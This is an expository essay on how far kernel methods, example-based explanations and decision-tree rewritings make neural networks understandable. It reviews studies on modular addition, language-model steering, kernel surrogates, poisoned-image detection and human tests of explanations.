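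Tansley and colleagues give another example that matters more for people who use AGOP to explain a model. Consider the function

$$f(x) = \tfrac{1}{10}\cos(100x_1) + x_2.$$

The first input, $x_1$, can move the output by at most 0.1 from the value of $x_2$. But the ripple is so steep that when $x_1$ is spread evenly between $-\pi$ and $\pi$, the diagonal entry of $G$ for $x_1$ is 50, compared with 1 for $x_2$. Ranking the inputs by AGOP would therefore make $x_1$ look by far the most important, although it is almost irrelevant. AGOP measures the effect of tiny changes, which can differ greatly from the effect of realistic ones. The lipstick experiment avoided this problem because the researchers replaced whole parts of the face.

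Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, derived an alternative that doesn't rely on a conjecture. They assume that training includes weight decay, a penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|W\|^2$ on large weights, and that it has settled. The gradient with respect to $W$ is then zero, so

$$\lambda W + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \nabla_{Wh}\ell_i \; h(x_i)^\top = 0,$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$ and $h(x_i)$ is the layer's input. Multiplying by $W^\top$ and rearranging gives the theorem:

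$$W^\top W = -\frac{1}{n\lambda}\sum_i \nabla_h \ell_i \; h(x_i)^\top.$$

Yeh and colleagues derived representer points using almost the same argument. Like theirs, this formula has a separate term for each training example, so in principle we could identify the examples responsible for a feature.

To distinguish the theorem's predictions from the ansatz's, Boix-Adsera and colleagues trained a network on the rule $0.02x_1x_2 + x_3x_4$. All but about one in 100,000 inputs were (1, 1, 0, 0), and the rest were random. The matrix from the theorem had a cosine similarity of 0.994 with the first layer's $W^\top W$, while AGOP's similarity was below 0.068. At the common input, the output is sensitive to small changes in $x_1$ and $x_2$ but not in $x_3$ or $x_4$, so $x_1$ and $x_2$ dominate AGOP. But the network needs larger weights to fit the larger term, $x_3x_4$, even though that term is zero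 for almost all inputs.

I think this case shows a limit of AGOP more than a mistake in it. AGOP describes what matters for typical inputs, while the weights also contain what the network has learned about rare ones. If the stamp appeared on only one scan in 100,000, AGOP could miss it, even if the network relied completely on the stamp whenever it was present.

The two approaches usually give similar results on ordinary data. An RFM that used the new formula instead of AGOP averaged 85.2% accuracy over 120 tabular datasets, compared with 85.1% for the original. Boix-Adsera and colleagues show that, for kernels that depend on a dot product, both matrices are sums of the same terms, weighted differently. The theorem requires weight decay, and its prediction correlates poorly with the network's weights for most of training.

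### Modular addition and the Fourier method

It is easier to check whether a kernel reveals what a network has learned when people already understand the network, such as one trained on modular addition. The task is to add two numbers $a$ and $b$ and give the remainder after dividing by a fixed number $p$, as when we add hours on a clock. The network receives each number as a list of $p$ entries, with a 1 in the position for that number and zeros elsewhere. It trains on some of the $p^2$ possible sums and has to work out the others.

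Networks often show "grokking" on this task. They quickly learn every training example but get almost all new sums wrong until much later in training, when their accuracy on new sums rises sharply.

In 2023, Nanda and colleagues worked out what a small transformer does after grokking, and Gromov found a solution for a simpler network. Both use waves, or Fourier features. The network turns each number into an angle and represents it with values such as $\cos(2\pi k a/p)$, where $k$ is the frequency. Multiplying waves for $a$ and $b$ then gives waves in their sum, through the identity

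$$\cos A \cos B - \sin A \sin B = \cos(A + B).$$

For each possible answer $c$, the network adds up $\cos(2\pi k(a + b - c)/p)$ over several frequencies. This is 1 at every frequency for the correct answer, while the values for wrong answers tend to cancel. For example, with $p = 5$, the correct answer to 3 + 4 is 2:

| Possible answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.50 |
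| 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.50 |

Gromov's network has one hidden layer, whose neurons square their inputs. Squaring $\cos A + \cos B$ produces the term $2\cos A\cos B$, which equals $\cos(A + B) + \cos(A - B)$. The network therefore has waves in both the sum and the difference of the two numbers, but the unwanted difference waves mostly cancel across neurons. Gromov's network uses every frequency, while Nanda's transformer uses only a few, which depend on the random starting weights.

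### What the Recursive Feature Machine learns

In *Emergence in non-neural models*, Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024) trained RFMs on arithmetic modulo 61 and found that they grok too. With one kernel, accuracy on new sums stayed near zero for about eight rounds and then rose sharply to 100%. The kernel machine fitted the training data perfectly in every round, so the improvement came entirely from the change in $M$.

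$M$ has 122 rows and columns, 61 for each number. For addition and subtraction, each row in the blocks that link the two numbers was a copy of the row above shifted one place sideways, a pattern Mallinar and colleagues call circulant. Each entry in these blocks depends only on the sum or difference of the two numbers it links, so the matrix reflects the structure of the task. Networks with one hidden layer learned the same kind of pattern in $W^\top W$, which had a correlation of at least 0.92 with the square root of their AGOP.

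This pattern was enough for an ordinary kernel machine to learn modular addition without any feature learning. Mallinar and colleagues filled one column of a block with random numbers, shifted it to make the other columns, and gave the resulting matrix to the kernel machine. The kernel machine did better than the RFM that learned its own matrix. We therefore learn very little from the particular numbers in the matrix, and trying to explain each of them would be a waste of time.

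The stripes are also connected to the Fourier method. If we shift a wave by one place, we get another wave of the same frequency, so waves are eigenvectors of every circulant matrix. Mallinar and colleagues prove that a kernel machine with suitable circulant matrices carries out the Fourier method exactly. They chose the matrices themselves, with a different one for each possible answer, and assumed that the training data contain every sum. The theorem therefore shows that circulant features can support the Fourier method, but it doesn't show that a trained RFM uses it. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026), however, describes the theorem as a proof that RFMs learn such features.

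Reading $M$ has helped researchers predict when an RFM will fail. Tomàs, Mallinar and Belkin (2026), in *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels*, relate patterns in $M$ to the symmetries of addition, such as getting the same answer when the two numbers are swapped. They trained an RFM on every sum modulo 61 except those that add a number to itself. Swapping the numbers in every sum leaves this training set unchanged, and the RFM got none of the 61 missing sums right. When they removed one more sum at random, which broke the symmetry, accuracy on the held-out sums rose to 98% with a Gaussian kernel. Removing sums in swapped pairs, such as 3 + 8 with 8 + 3, didn't help, no matter how many they removed.

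Removing just one of the model's 3,660 training examples improved it by a surprisingly large amount. This shows what understanding a kernel's features can do, although scans and sentences don't have symmetries as exact as those of arithmetic.

### Features in the tangent kernel's eigenvectors

In *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, Lin (2025) looks for the network's features in the tangent kernel. She computes the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of inputs in a dataset and finds its eigenvectors. Each eigenvector assigns one number to every input, as a feature does.

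For the earlier pair of scans with a similarity of 0.9, the eigenvector with the larger eigenvalue gives both scans the same number, so it represents what they have in common. The other gives them opposite numbers and represents how they differ. With thousands of inputs, an eigenvector might separate the passages that have a certain property from those that don't. We can also score a new input $x$ by adding up its kernel values with the stored inputs, each multiplied by the number that the eigenvector $\psi$ gives to that input:

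$$F(x) = \sum_i \psi(x_i) K(x_i, x).$$

Lin trained a network like Gromov's on addition modulo 29. The largest eigenvalues formed two blocks of 56, with a sharp drop after each. The 14 different frequencies each have a sine and a cosine, so one family of waves fills 28 dimensions and two fill 56. Lin scored each block's overlap with each family from 0 to 28. The first block scored 27.54 for the waves in the separate numbers $a$ and $b$, and the second scored 26.53 for the waves in their sum and difference. Random vectors scored about 1.8.

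Both matches are almost perfect, but the first is poor evidence of learning because Lin found that the first block already matched the waves before training. The first layer's share of the kernel contains the factor $x \cdot x'$, which is zero unless two sums have a number in common. With the inputs encoded this way, that factor alone produces waves in $a$ and $b$.

The second block is more informative. It matched the waves in the sum only weakly at the start, but the match improved during training, fastest at about the time the network began to get new sums right.

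The transformer provides stronger evidence, because neither the task nor the input format determines which frequencies it uses. In one training run, it used frequencies 1 and 12. Lin calculated the tangent kernel separately for several groups of weights. In most groups, the top five eigenvectors matched the waves in $a$ and $b$ at those two frequencies, with scores of about 3.9 out of 4. For the weights that produce the final output, the top five matched the waves in the sum, with a score of 3.97. The kernel therefore showed both what this transformer had learned and which part of it dealt with the sum.

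### Whether the kernel would have revealed the method

All of these comparisons used a method researchers already knew. Someone who didn't know it would have seen less, and how much less depends on the task and the kernel.

The stripes in an RFM's matrix for addition are easy to see and might lead a mathematician to think of shifts and then waves. Mallinar and colleagues write that the structure for multiplication was "not at all obvious". The stripes appeared only after they reordered the rows and columns by discrete logarithm.

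For example, the powers of 2 modulo 5 are 2, 4, 3 and 1, and then they repeat. Since $4 = 2^2$ and $3 = 2^3$, we can multiply 4 by 3 by adding the exponents, which gives $2^5$, or 2. Reordering the numbers as 2, 4, 3, 1 therefore turns multiplication into addition. To someone who didn't think of reordering them, the matrix would look like noise, although it contains the same kind of pattern.

Lin's eigenvectors are hard to interpret for a different reason. When many eigenvalues are nearly equal, the individual eigenvectors can be almost any mixture of the underlying features, so Lin compares whole blocks when scoring. Someone who plotted one of the 56 eigenvectors in a block would probably see a mix of many waves instead of a single clean one. The block size is a clue, but mainly for someone already counting waves. The transformer would have been easier to interpret because it uses only two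 frequencies.

Even a correct list of features would leave part of the method unexplained. A mathematician could guess that the network uses the trigonometric identity if the list showed waves in $a$ and $b$ in one place and waves in $a + b$ in another. But the list doesn't show how the network multiplies the waves, removes the waves in $a - b$, or chooses an answer. People found these steps by examining the weights and activations.

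So I think a skilled investigator could have got good hints from these kernels, and used them to test a guess quickly, but could not have read the method from them. A list of similar training examples would have helped much less. Knowing that a network's answer to 3 + 4 depended on what it had learned from 3 + 5 and 2 + 4 would be unlikely to make anyone think of waves.

### Grammar in a small language model

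Lin also tried the method on Gemma-3-270M, a language model with about 270 million weights, whose features nobody fully knows. The dataset was 1,024 short passages from simple children's stories. For each passage, a separate program labelled the grammatical category of the word the model predicted next, such as noun or past-tense verb.

For each of the model's 18 layers, Lin calculated the top 25 eigenvectors of a tangent kernel based on one group of that layer's weights. Lin used half of the passages to choose the eigenvector that best matched each grammatical label, and the other half to test it. The score is the probability that a random passage with the label ranks above a random passage without it, so guessing would give 0.5. For comparison, Lin did the same with the top 25 principal components of the activations, which are the directions in which the activations vary most.

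| Feature of the predicted word | Tangent kernel | Principal components |
|---|---|---|
| Noun | 0.994 | 0.964 |
| Verb | 0.968 | 0.934 |
| Plural | 0.799 | 0.718 |
| Determiner ("the", "my") | 0.758 | 0.717 |
| Third person | 0.841 | 0.859 |

The tangent kernel did better on 13 of the 14 features, all but third person. The improvement was usually modest, and principal components are a weak baseline. Lin didn't compare the method with a sparse autoencoder, because the dataset was probably too small to train one.

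The labels also helped to pick the best of 450 eigenvectors for each feature, so the scores don't show whether a person could have recognised those features unaided. For one eigenvector, however, anyone who read the 20 highest-scoring passages could guess that it represents a verb form that is about to follow. Fifteen of them end in "to", as in "Lily started to", and the other five end in phrases such as "didn't" or "I can", which also usually come before the basic form of a verb.

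Lin describes the results as "correlational, not causal". The eigenvectors match grammatical features, but Lin didn't alter the model to test whether its predictions would change. A network could contain information about plurals that has little effect on its output.

### Changing what a model writes

The causal evidence for language models comes from RFMs. In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) start with a set of prompts labelled by whether they involve a concept such as Shakespearean English. As few as 64 prompts can be enough. They record the model's activations for each prompt and train an RFM on each layer's activations to predict the label. The top eigenvector of each RFM's AGOP matrix is the direction in which changing the activations most affects the prediction.

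They then add a multiple of this direction to the model's activations while it writes:

$$\tilde{h} = h + \varepsilon c,$$

where $c$ is the direction for that layer and $\varepsilon$ sets the strength. This made the model write in Shakespearean English or in verse, switch between human languages, or use a different programming language. Adding the directions for two concepts together could produce both at once. So the directions do more than correlate with the concepts, because changing them changes the output in the expected way.

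The study, *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*, appeared in *Science* in February 2026. Radhakrishnan, a co-author, told MIT News that not all of the concepts in language models are actively exposed. The team next wants to adapt the steering to specific inputs, according to UC San Diego Today.

This evidence supports the claim that kernel methods can find features that a network responds to, but it doesn't show that the network uses the same directions when it runs normally. Adding a large vector at every layer may produce activations that ordinary text never would. A more direct test would be to remove the direction while the model is writing verse without being steered, and check whether it switches to prose.

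The kernel machine's contribution is also fairly small in some tests. One task was to use the activations of Llama-3.1-8B to detect false statements in text. When Beaglehole and colleagues combined all the layers, RFMs were right 93.8% of the time and logistic regression 93.5%. With only the best layer, logistic regression did slightly better, at 92.8% against 91.6%. RFMs had a clearer advantage on some other datasets, and they could steer models towards some concepts where earlier methods failed.

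Other researchers treat RFMs as one option among several. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) extracts concept directions with RFMs and four simpler methods, including logistic regression and the difference between average activations. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) also uses both RFMs and simpler methods, and again starts from prompts that people have labelled for the concept.

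The direction for Shakespearean English is a list of thousands of numbers, and we know what it means only because someone chose the concept in advance and labeled examples of it. If the clinic suspected that its network relied on the hospital's stamp, it could label some scans, find the direction for "stamp" and test the effect of changing the activations. But unlike the AGOP picture that drew attention to people's eyes, this method wouldn't have revealed the stamp to a clinic that didn't already suspect it.

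## Whether weighted training examples give people a usable explanation

A clinic that doesn't know which concept to look for could instead ask which training scans led to a prediction and how much each one counted. This explanation is usable only if the weights match what the network does and people can learn something from the list. Engel and colleagues tested the first condition, and other researchers have tested lists of examples on people.

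### A surrogate built from the trained network

The path kernel requires a record of the whole training run, but Engel and colleagues use only the final weights. A classifier has a separate output for each class, and each output has its own gradient. With 50,000 training images and ten classes, a tangent kernel that compares every pair of outputs for every pair of images has 250 billion values. Engel and colleagues keep only the comparisons between outputs for the same class, and add them up:

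$$K(x, x') = \frac{\sum_c g_c(x) \cdot g_c(x')}{\sqrt{\sum_c \|g_c(x)\|^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_c \|g_c(x')\|^2}},$$

where $g_c(x)$ is the gradient of the output for class $c$. This "trace" kernel has a hundredth as many values. The denominator keeps every score between −1 and 1. Without it, a training example with gradients ten times as long would have ten times as high a score with every query.

They then fit a kernel machine with this kernel, using the training labels rather than the network's outputs. The kernel machine isn't trained to copy the network, so if it agrees with the network more closely than another good classifier would, the closer agreement is due to the kernel.

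Their rank correlation, Kendall's $\tau$, compares test inputs two at a time. For each pair, the surrogate's confidence in the correct class either puts the two in the same order as the network's or reverses them, and

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

Across eight combinations of network and dataset, $\tau$ ranged from 0.70 for MobileNetV2, an image classifier, to 0.88 for a small network that classified pictures of clothing. BERT-base, a language model fine-tuned to judge whether sentences are grammatical, scored 0.78. If we ignore ties, these surrogates put 85–94% of pairs in the same order as the network, compared with 50% for guessing.

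Equal accuracy is a much weaker test, since two models can be wrong about different inputs. Engel and colleagues' results for ResNet-18, an image classifier with 93% accuracy, show how little it reveals:

| Kernel | Surrogate's accuracy minus network's (percentage points) | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Trace kernel | −0.30 | 0.78 |
| Trace kernel with shortened gradients | −0.20 | 0.74 |
| Trace kernel without the denominator | −0.52 | 0.66 |
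| Last-layer activations only | −0.20 | 0.63 |
| Gradients summed over classes, then shortened | −0.30 | 0.41 |

The first and last kernels have the same accuracy, although the first follows the network's confidence far more closely. However, they scored similarly, 0.75 and 0.71, on a separate measure of whether the surrogate and the network make the same mistakes. The rank correlation is computed only for the correct class, so it isn't a complete test of faithfulness either.

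Even the best surrogate for ResNet-18 reverses the order of about one pair in nine. Engel and colleagues also found that related surrogates stopped behaving like the network when attackers altered the inputs. They acknowledge that a high correlation doesn't guarantee the surrogate and the network "reason" in the same way.

Computing the full trace kernel on one graphics processor took 389 hours for ResNet-18 and 1,200 hours, or 50 days, for BERT-base. Shortening each gradient to 10,240 numbers by random projection, as TRAK does, cut these times to 1.12 hours and 22 minutes. The correlation for BERT-base fell only from 0.81 to 0.80 in this comparison. A clinic could therefore compute a fairly faithful surrogate of a network this size.

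### Thousands of tiny contributions

Engel and colleagues plotted how much each training image contributed to a prediction. In every prediction they plotted, the images with the largest contributions added little compared with all the others combined. They conclude that showing people only the top few images, without the whole distribution, could mislead them.

Suppose, for example, that the clinic's surrogate stores 5,000 malignant and 5,000 benign scans, and that a positive output means "malignant". For two new scans, P and Q, the same five malignant scans make the largest contributions, 0.004 each. The other malignant scans contribute an average of 0.001 for P and 0.0005 for Q. The benign scans contribute an average of −0.0006 for both.

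| Stored scans | Contribution to P | Contribution to Q |
|---|---|---|
| Five largest | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| Other 4,995 malignant | +5.00 | +2.50 |
| 5,000 benign | −3.00 | −3.00 |
| Output | +2.02 | −0.48 |

A doctor looking at the top five training examples would see the same pictures for both scans, although the model classes P as malignant and Q as benign. The five supply only 1% of P's output, and without them the output would still be 2.00. The doctor learns which malignant scans count most in favour of "malignant". That might suggest what the network responds to, but it doesn't explain either prediction.

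Reading the whole list isn't practical, since 10,000 scans at one second each would take nearly three hours. The totals for each class fit on one line, but "malignant scans +5, benign scans −3" does little more than restate the prediction. *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs*, by Suresh, Lewis and colleagues, describes a compromise, an interface for heartbeat recordings that shows individual neighbours of a recording together with a summary of all the neighbours. Users can also edit the recording and watch the output change, so they can find out which differences affect the output. They can't learn this from the examples alone.

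It isn't clear how much of the even spread comes from the networks themselves rather than the kernel. Engel and colleagues think the denominator in their kernel causes it, because kernels without one gave a different pattern. The version without a denominator was less faithful for both networks in their comparison, which is some reason to trust the more even spread. But predictions can depend heavily on a few examples, like the four children in Koh and Liang's hospital data. A simple safeguard would be to show any list of top examples with the share of the output they account for.

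### Finding poisoned images

The same kernels did extremely well at a different task, detecting images altered to make a network misclassify them. Engel and colleagues put a yellow square on a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images and changed the labels of those images to one chosen class. A network trained on this data then assigned that class to new images with the square. To detect such images, the researchers found the five training images most similar to each test image under the kernel, and flagged the test image if at least three of the five had the square.

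With the trace kernel, the method flagged every image that had the square, and 99.99% of the images it flagged had one. Most of the other kernels worked almost as well, even when they were poor surrogates for the network. Without its denominator, the trace kernel had a rank correlation of only 0.13 with the network on the altered test images, but the method still flagged 99.97% of them. The exception was the kernel that used only the last layer. Fewer than 2% of the images flagged with it had the square.

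This is consistent with the finding about tiny contributions, because the test uses only the similarity scores and ignores the contributions. Thousands of training images shared one conspicuous property that determined the network's answer, so any five close neighbours were likely to have it, whether or not the weighting was faithful.

The researchers also knew which training images they had altered. An investigator who didn't know this would have to look at the five neighbours and notice the square. A yellow square would be easy to notice, and the hospital's stamp probably would be too, but the changes that Koh and Liang made to training images were invisible.

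### Whether people like examples

Engel and colleagues did not test their explanations on people. Researchers who have tested example-based explanations on people mostly used simpler ones, such as the two or three training examples closest to the query, without weights. Their results therefore apply directly to short lists of similar cases, and only indirectly to kernel machines.

Jeyakumar and colleagues found that people generally like such lists. Their 455 participants made 4,970 choices between two explanations of the same prediction. When nearest examples were an option, participants chose them 89.6% of the time for photographs, 84.8% for heartbeat recordings and 70.9% for spoken words. For the sentiment of tweets, they chose examples only 43.7% of the time and preferred a method that highlights words.

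The participants only had to say which explanation was better, and their preferences can be misleading. Jeyakumar and colleagues mention heatmaps that highlighted the sky around an aeroplane instead of the aeroplane itself, and suggest that people disliked explanations that didn't match their intuition. But if a network recognises aeroplanes by the sky, the unpopular heatmap reveals a problem that a reassuring row of similar aeroplanes would hide.

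*The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface* (Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook, 2019) found a similar problem among 1,150 users of QuickDraw, a website where a network tries to guess what people are drawing. When the network failed to guess correctly, some users saw typical drawings of the object they had meant to draw. Microsoft's *Image recognition* illustrates this with an avocado, for which users saw drawings that the system had used to learn what avocados look like. Users who saw such drawings felt they understood the system better and rated it as more capable, even though it had just failed.

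Other users saw comparisons with similar drawings, and their opinion of the system did not always improve. Cai and colleagues suggest that the comparisons sometimes exposed the system's limitations. The comparisons could therefore be the better explanation for someone deciding how far to trust a system.

### Whether people can predict the model

Asking people to predict what a model will do with a new input is a stricter test of their understanding. The clinic would need this understanding to anticipate how its network would handle scans from a new machine. Few of the studies use this test, because participants usually see the model's prediction and judge whether it is right.

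*Evaluating XAI* compared explanations by rules with explanations by example. According to a reader's notes on the paper, rules helped participants identify which factor had decided the advice they received, but neither kind of explanation helped them learn to predict the system's behaviour. Notes are weak evidence, and one study can't settle the question. Still, the result is what we would expect if people can see that two cases are similar without knowing which similarity the system uses.

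### Whether people catch the model's mistakes

Examples can make errors harder to spot. In two experiments with 349 people, *Play MNIST For Me!* (2021) found that participants who saw similar examples judged a digit classifier's mistakes as more correct. This makes sense if a badly written 4 appears next to the 9s it most resembles. The examples give a fair idea of why the network classified it as a 9, so the answer looks reasonable. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a survey, also reports that explanations by example often increase people's reliance on a model even when it is wrong.

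Choosing different examples can reduce the problem. Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, asked 98 people to judge a network's readings of digits in Kannada, an Indian script that was meant to be unfamiliar to them. Each person saw 36 digits, half of them misread, with three training examples for each. One group saw the network's nearest neighbours, and the other saw typical examples of the class the network had predicted.

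The group with typical examples judged 70% of the readings correctly and took about 13 seconds per digit, compared with 65% and 16 seconds for the other group. They were more sceptical of the misreadings but not of the correct readings. However, they did not rate the explanations as more helpful or trust the system more.

The typical examples were more useful than the nearest neighbours, although they were less similar to the digit in question. Likewise, a doctor who wants to know whether a scan really looks malignant may need textbook cases. A kernel supplies only the cases that the network treats as similar, which are what an engineer needs to understand why the network classified the scan as malignant. But Ford and Keane had no group that saw no examples, so we can't tell whether either kind of example helped.

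In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 non-experts to accept or reject a network's labels for photographs. Everyone saw the network's confidence, and some also saw either a heatmap or the three nearest training images from the predicted class. Two-thirds of the labels in the image pool were wrong, half of these because the researchers had altered the photographs to fool the network.

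People who saw examples were right 76.1% of the time on photographs of a thousand kinds of object, compared with 72.4% for people who saw only the confidence. On photographs of dog breeds, examples lowered accuracy from 61.7% to 57.2%. Someone who rejected every label would have been right about 67% of the time, which is better than either group did on dog breeds.

The reason seems to be that people can see some errors for themselves but not others. If the network mistakes a bee-eater for a lorikeet, pictures of real lorikeets make the error obvious, because lorikeets have a distinctive blue and orange pattern. But if it mistakes one breed of dog for a very similar one, the examples look right to non-experts. The harm came from the altered photographs. On ordinary photographs of dogs, weighted to match how often each kind of case occurs, people with examples reached 82.9%, slightly better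 than the network's confidence alone (81.1%) and clearly better than people with no examples.

Nguyen and colleagues repeated the object test with 11 machine-learning researchers. The six who saw examples were right 76.7% of the time, and the five who saw heatmaps were right 68.0% of the time. With so few people, this result is only suggestive, but the main study also favoured examples over heatmaps for everyday objects.

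### Neighbours that reveal where a model fails

Examples helped more in a smaller study where people also saw how the model had performed on those examples. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked each of 26 people to judge either whether a person earned more than $50,000 or which of five professions an online biography described. For each case, they saw the model's prediction and either the weight of each input feature or the two nearest training examples. Each example included its true label and the model's prediction for it.

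| Condition | Income | Profession |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 61.1% | 60.0% |
| Model alone | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| People with model and feature weights | 60.6% | 64.4% |
| People with model and examples | 71.1% | 71.2% |

People with examples did better than people alone or the model alone. They couldn't have done this by copying the neighbours' labels, which would have scored 63% for income and 60% for professions.

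Much of the benefit seems to have come from seeing the model's past mistakes. Participants sometimes answered correctly and then saw the model make a wrong prediction. They kept their correct answer in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had also been wrong about both neighbours, but in only 7 of the 13 where it had been right about both. Some participants also noticed new clues in the examples, such as an organisation in a similar biography that pointed to a teacher.

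The size of the improvement is uncertain. Participants always worked alone first and then saw the same cases again, and no group saw the prediction without an explanation, so part of the gain may come from practice and from the prediction itself. Most participants had experience with machine learning, and the models were random forests (collections of decision trees), not deep networks. Chen and colleagues call their statistical analysis exploratory and note that earlier studies disagree about whether examples or feature weights are better at preventing overreliance.

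Still, this kind of help doesn't require a faithful weighting. The clinic could provide it by showing a doctor two similar scans with their confirmed diagnoses and the network's prediction for each. The network must not have trained on these scans, because a deep network often gets nearly all its training examples right, which would hide most of its weaknesses.

### Two or three examples, and what to do with the differences

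People may not be able to use a long list of contributions, even though a longer list should give a fuller picture of a prediction that sums thousands of them. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Comparables XAI*, asked 330 people to estimate house prices or salaries using one to four similar cases. Their errors were lower with two or three cases than with one, but rose again with four.

How the cases were presented also mattered. Estate agents often value a house by starting from the price of a similar one and adjusting for the differences, and Zhang and colleagues had a model do the same in small steps. In one example, a comparable house sold for $600,000. Reducing its living area to match the house being valued takes off $76,800, improving its condition adds $2,800, and moving it slightly closer to the city centre adds $44,800, giving an estimate of about $571,000.

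People who saw these stepwise adjustments made smaller errors and gave narrower ranges for the true value than people who saw plain examples. A cruder method, which assumed that each difference changes the price at a constant rate, was not clearly better than plain examples. The stepwise version follows the model's predictions from one case to the other, so it shows people how much each difference affects the model's prediction, which a plain kernel score does not.

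Researchers have also begun to use language models in place of human participants. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) uses a model to simulate a person who sees a prediction with its two nearest neighbours. Researchers could compare many kinds of list cheaply this way, but a language model may easily process a list that would overwhelm a person, so they would still need to check the important results with people.

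### When examples are enough

Training examples seem to be enough when the person looking at them can fill in what they leave out. Someone cleaning a dataset can see that a label is wrong or that five images have the same yellow square, and can fix the data without knowing how the network represents either. Someone checking labels on everyday photographs can see that a bird labeled as a lorikeet isn't one. For both tasks a short list of examples is enough, and it may not matter much whether the weights are exact.

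An experienced radiologist might be in the same position with scans, since a specialist can see differences that other people miss. This hope is reasonable but unproven, because most participants in these studies were laypeople or machine-learning researchers. The clinic could test it by giving some radiologists the network's prediction alone and others the prediction with examples, including plenty of cases that the network gets wrong, and counting how many errors each group catches. This would be a much better test than asking the radiologists which version they prefer.

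Examples aren't enough when nobody can see the difference that matters, or when the question is how the network will treat a new kind of input. A more faithful kernel wouldn't solve this, since it would still only produce a list of similar scans. Zhang and colleagues' adjustments come closer to an answer, but they rely on named inputs, such as living area and distance from the centre, and the pixels of a scan have no such names.

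## Whether a simpler type of model is easier to understand

Kernel machines are only one of the simpler forms a trained network can take. Researchers have also rewritten networks exactly as decision trees, as collections of linear formulas and, for language models, as one set of matrices per input. Many people consider trees and linear models the most readable kinds of model. If a familiar form were enough to make a network understandable, these versions should be easier to understand than the kernel version.

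### A network made of linear pieces

A common type of neuron, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), outputs $\max(0, z)$, where $z$ is the weighted sum of its inputs. The neuron is either on and outputs $z$, or off and outputs zero. As long as no neuron switches between on and off, the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds, so its output is a linear formula of the input plus a constant. Each combination of on and off neurons therefore has its own region of input space and its own formula.

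Here is a network with two inputs and three hidden neurons:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \max(0,\, x_1) + \max(0,\, x_2) - 2\max(0,\, x_1 + x_2 - 1).$$

If both inputs are 0 or 1, the output is 1 when exactly one of them is 1, as in the two-neuron network earlier. Three neurons have eight on-off combinations, but one can't occur here, because two inputs that aren't positive can't add up to more than 1. The other seven give these regions:

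| Is $x_1 > 0$? | Is $x_2 > 0$? | Is $x_1 + x_2 > 1$? | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | $0$ |
| No | Yes | No | $x_2$ |
| No | Yes | Yes | $2 - 2x_1 - x_2$ |
| Yes | No | No | $x_1$ |
| Yes | No | Yes | $2 - x_1 - 2x_2$ |
| Yes | Yes | No | $x_1 + x_2$ |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | $2 - x_1 - x_2$ |

The table is a decision tree when read from left to right. The first question is about $x_1$ and the second is about $x_2$. Unless both answers are "no", the question about the sum comes last. Across all its branches, the tree has six questions and seven leaves, and it gives the same output as the network for every input.

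The tree makes it easier to see that increasing either input lowers the output whenever the sum is above 1. But the tree already takes seven lines to write, compared with one for the network.

### How fast the pieces multiply

With one hidden layer of $n$ neurons and $d$ inputs, the largest possible number of regions is

$$\binom{n}{0} + \binom{n}{1} + \dots + \binom{n}{d}.$$

Three neurons with two inputs can produce up to 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 regions. A hundred neurons can produce up to 5,051 regions with two inputs and about 19 trillion with ten. If there are at least as many inputs as neurons, as there often are with images, all $2^n$ combinations of $n$ neurons being on or off can occur.

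Depth can multiply regions even when there is only one input. The function

$$t(x) = 2\max(0,\, x) - 4\max\left(0,\, x - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1. If we feed its output into a second copy, that copy runs through its whole range twice, so the result rises and falls twice. Every further copy doubles the number of pieces. Ten layers of two neurons each produce 1,024 pieces between 0 and 1, whereas 20 neurons in a single layer can produce at most 21.

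A trained network can have far fewer regions than the maximum. But Lee and Jaakkola (2019), in *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, designed a type of network in which $M$ neurons encode a tree with $2^M$ leaves. They count this as an advantage because the branches share weights, which they no longer do once the tree is written out.

### "Neural Networks are Decision Trees"

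The table's method works for any ReLU network. We go through the neurons one at a time, layer by layer, and branch on whether each is on. The formula for each later neuron's input depends on which earlier neurons are on, so the tests for deeper layers differ from branch to branch. *Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) gives this construction for fully connected and convolutional networks. The first version of the paper concluded that networks are "interpretable by design" and that the black-box view is obsolete. The final version makes more cautious claims.

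One of Aytekin's examples is a network that learned to approximate $x^2$. The equivalent decision tree starts with 16 leaves, but only five remain after removing the branches that no input can reach. A function of one number in five pieces is easy to read. However, the depth of the full tree equals the number of hidden neurons, and a single layer with 64 filters produces at least $2^{64}$ branches, or about 18 billion billion.

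A tree converted from a network can be hard to understand because of its individual nodes as well as its size. Lipton's example of a tree node, "diastolic blood pressure over 150", makes sense by itself, but each node in a converted tree tests whether a weighted sum of the inputs is above zero. If the clinic converted its scan network, the test at the top of the tree might involve thousands of pixels, each with its own weight. The network's first neuron computes the same sum, so someone who can't say what the neuron detects can't say what the test means either. As with kernels, the conversion only moves the difficulty, in this case from the neuron to the test.

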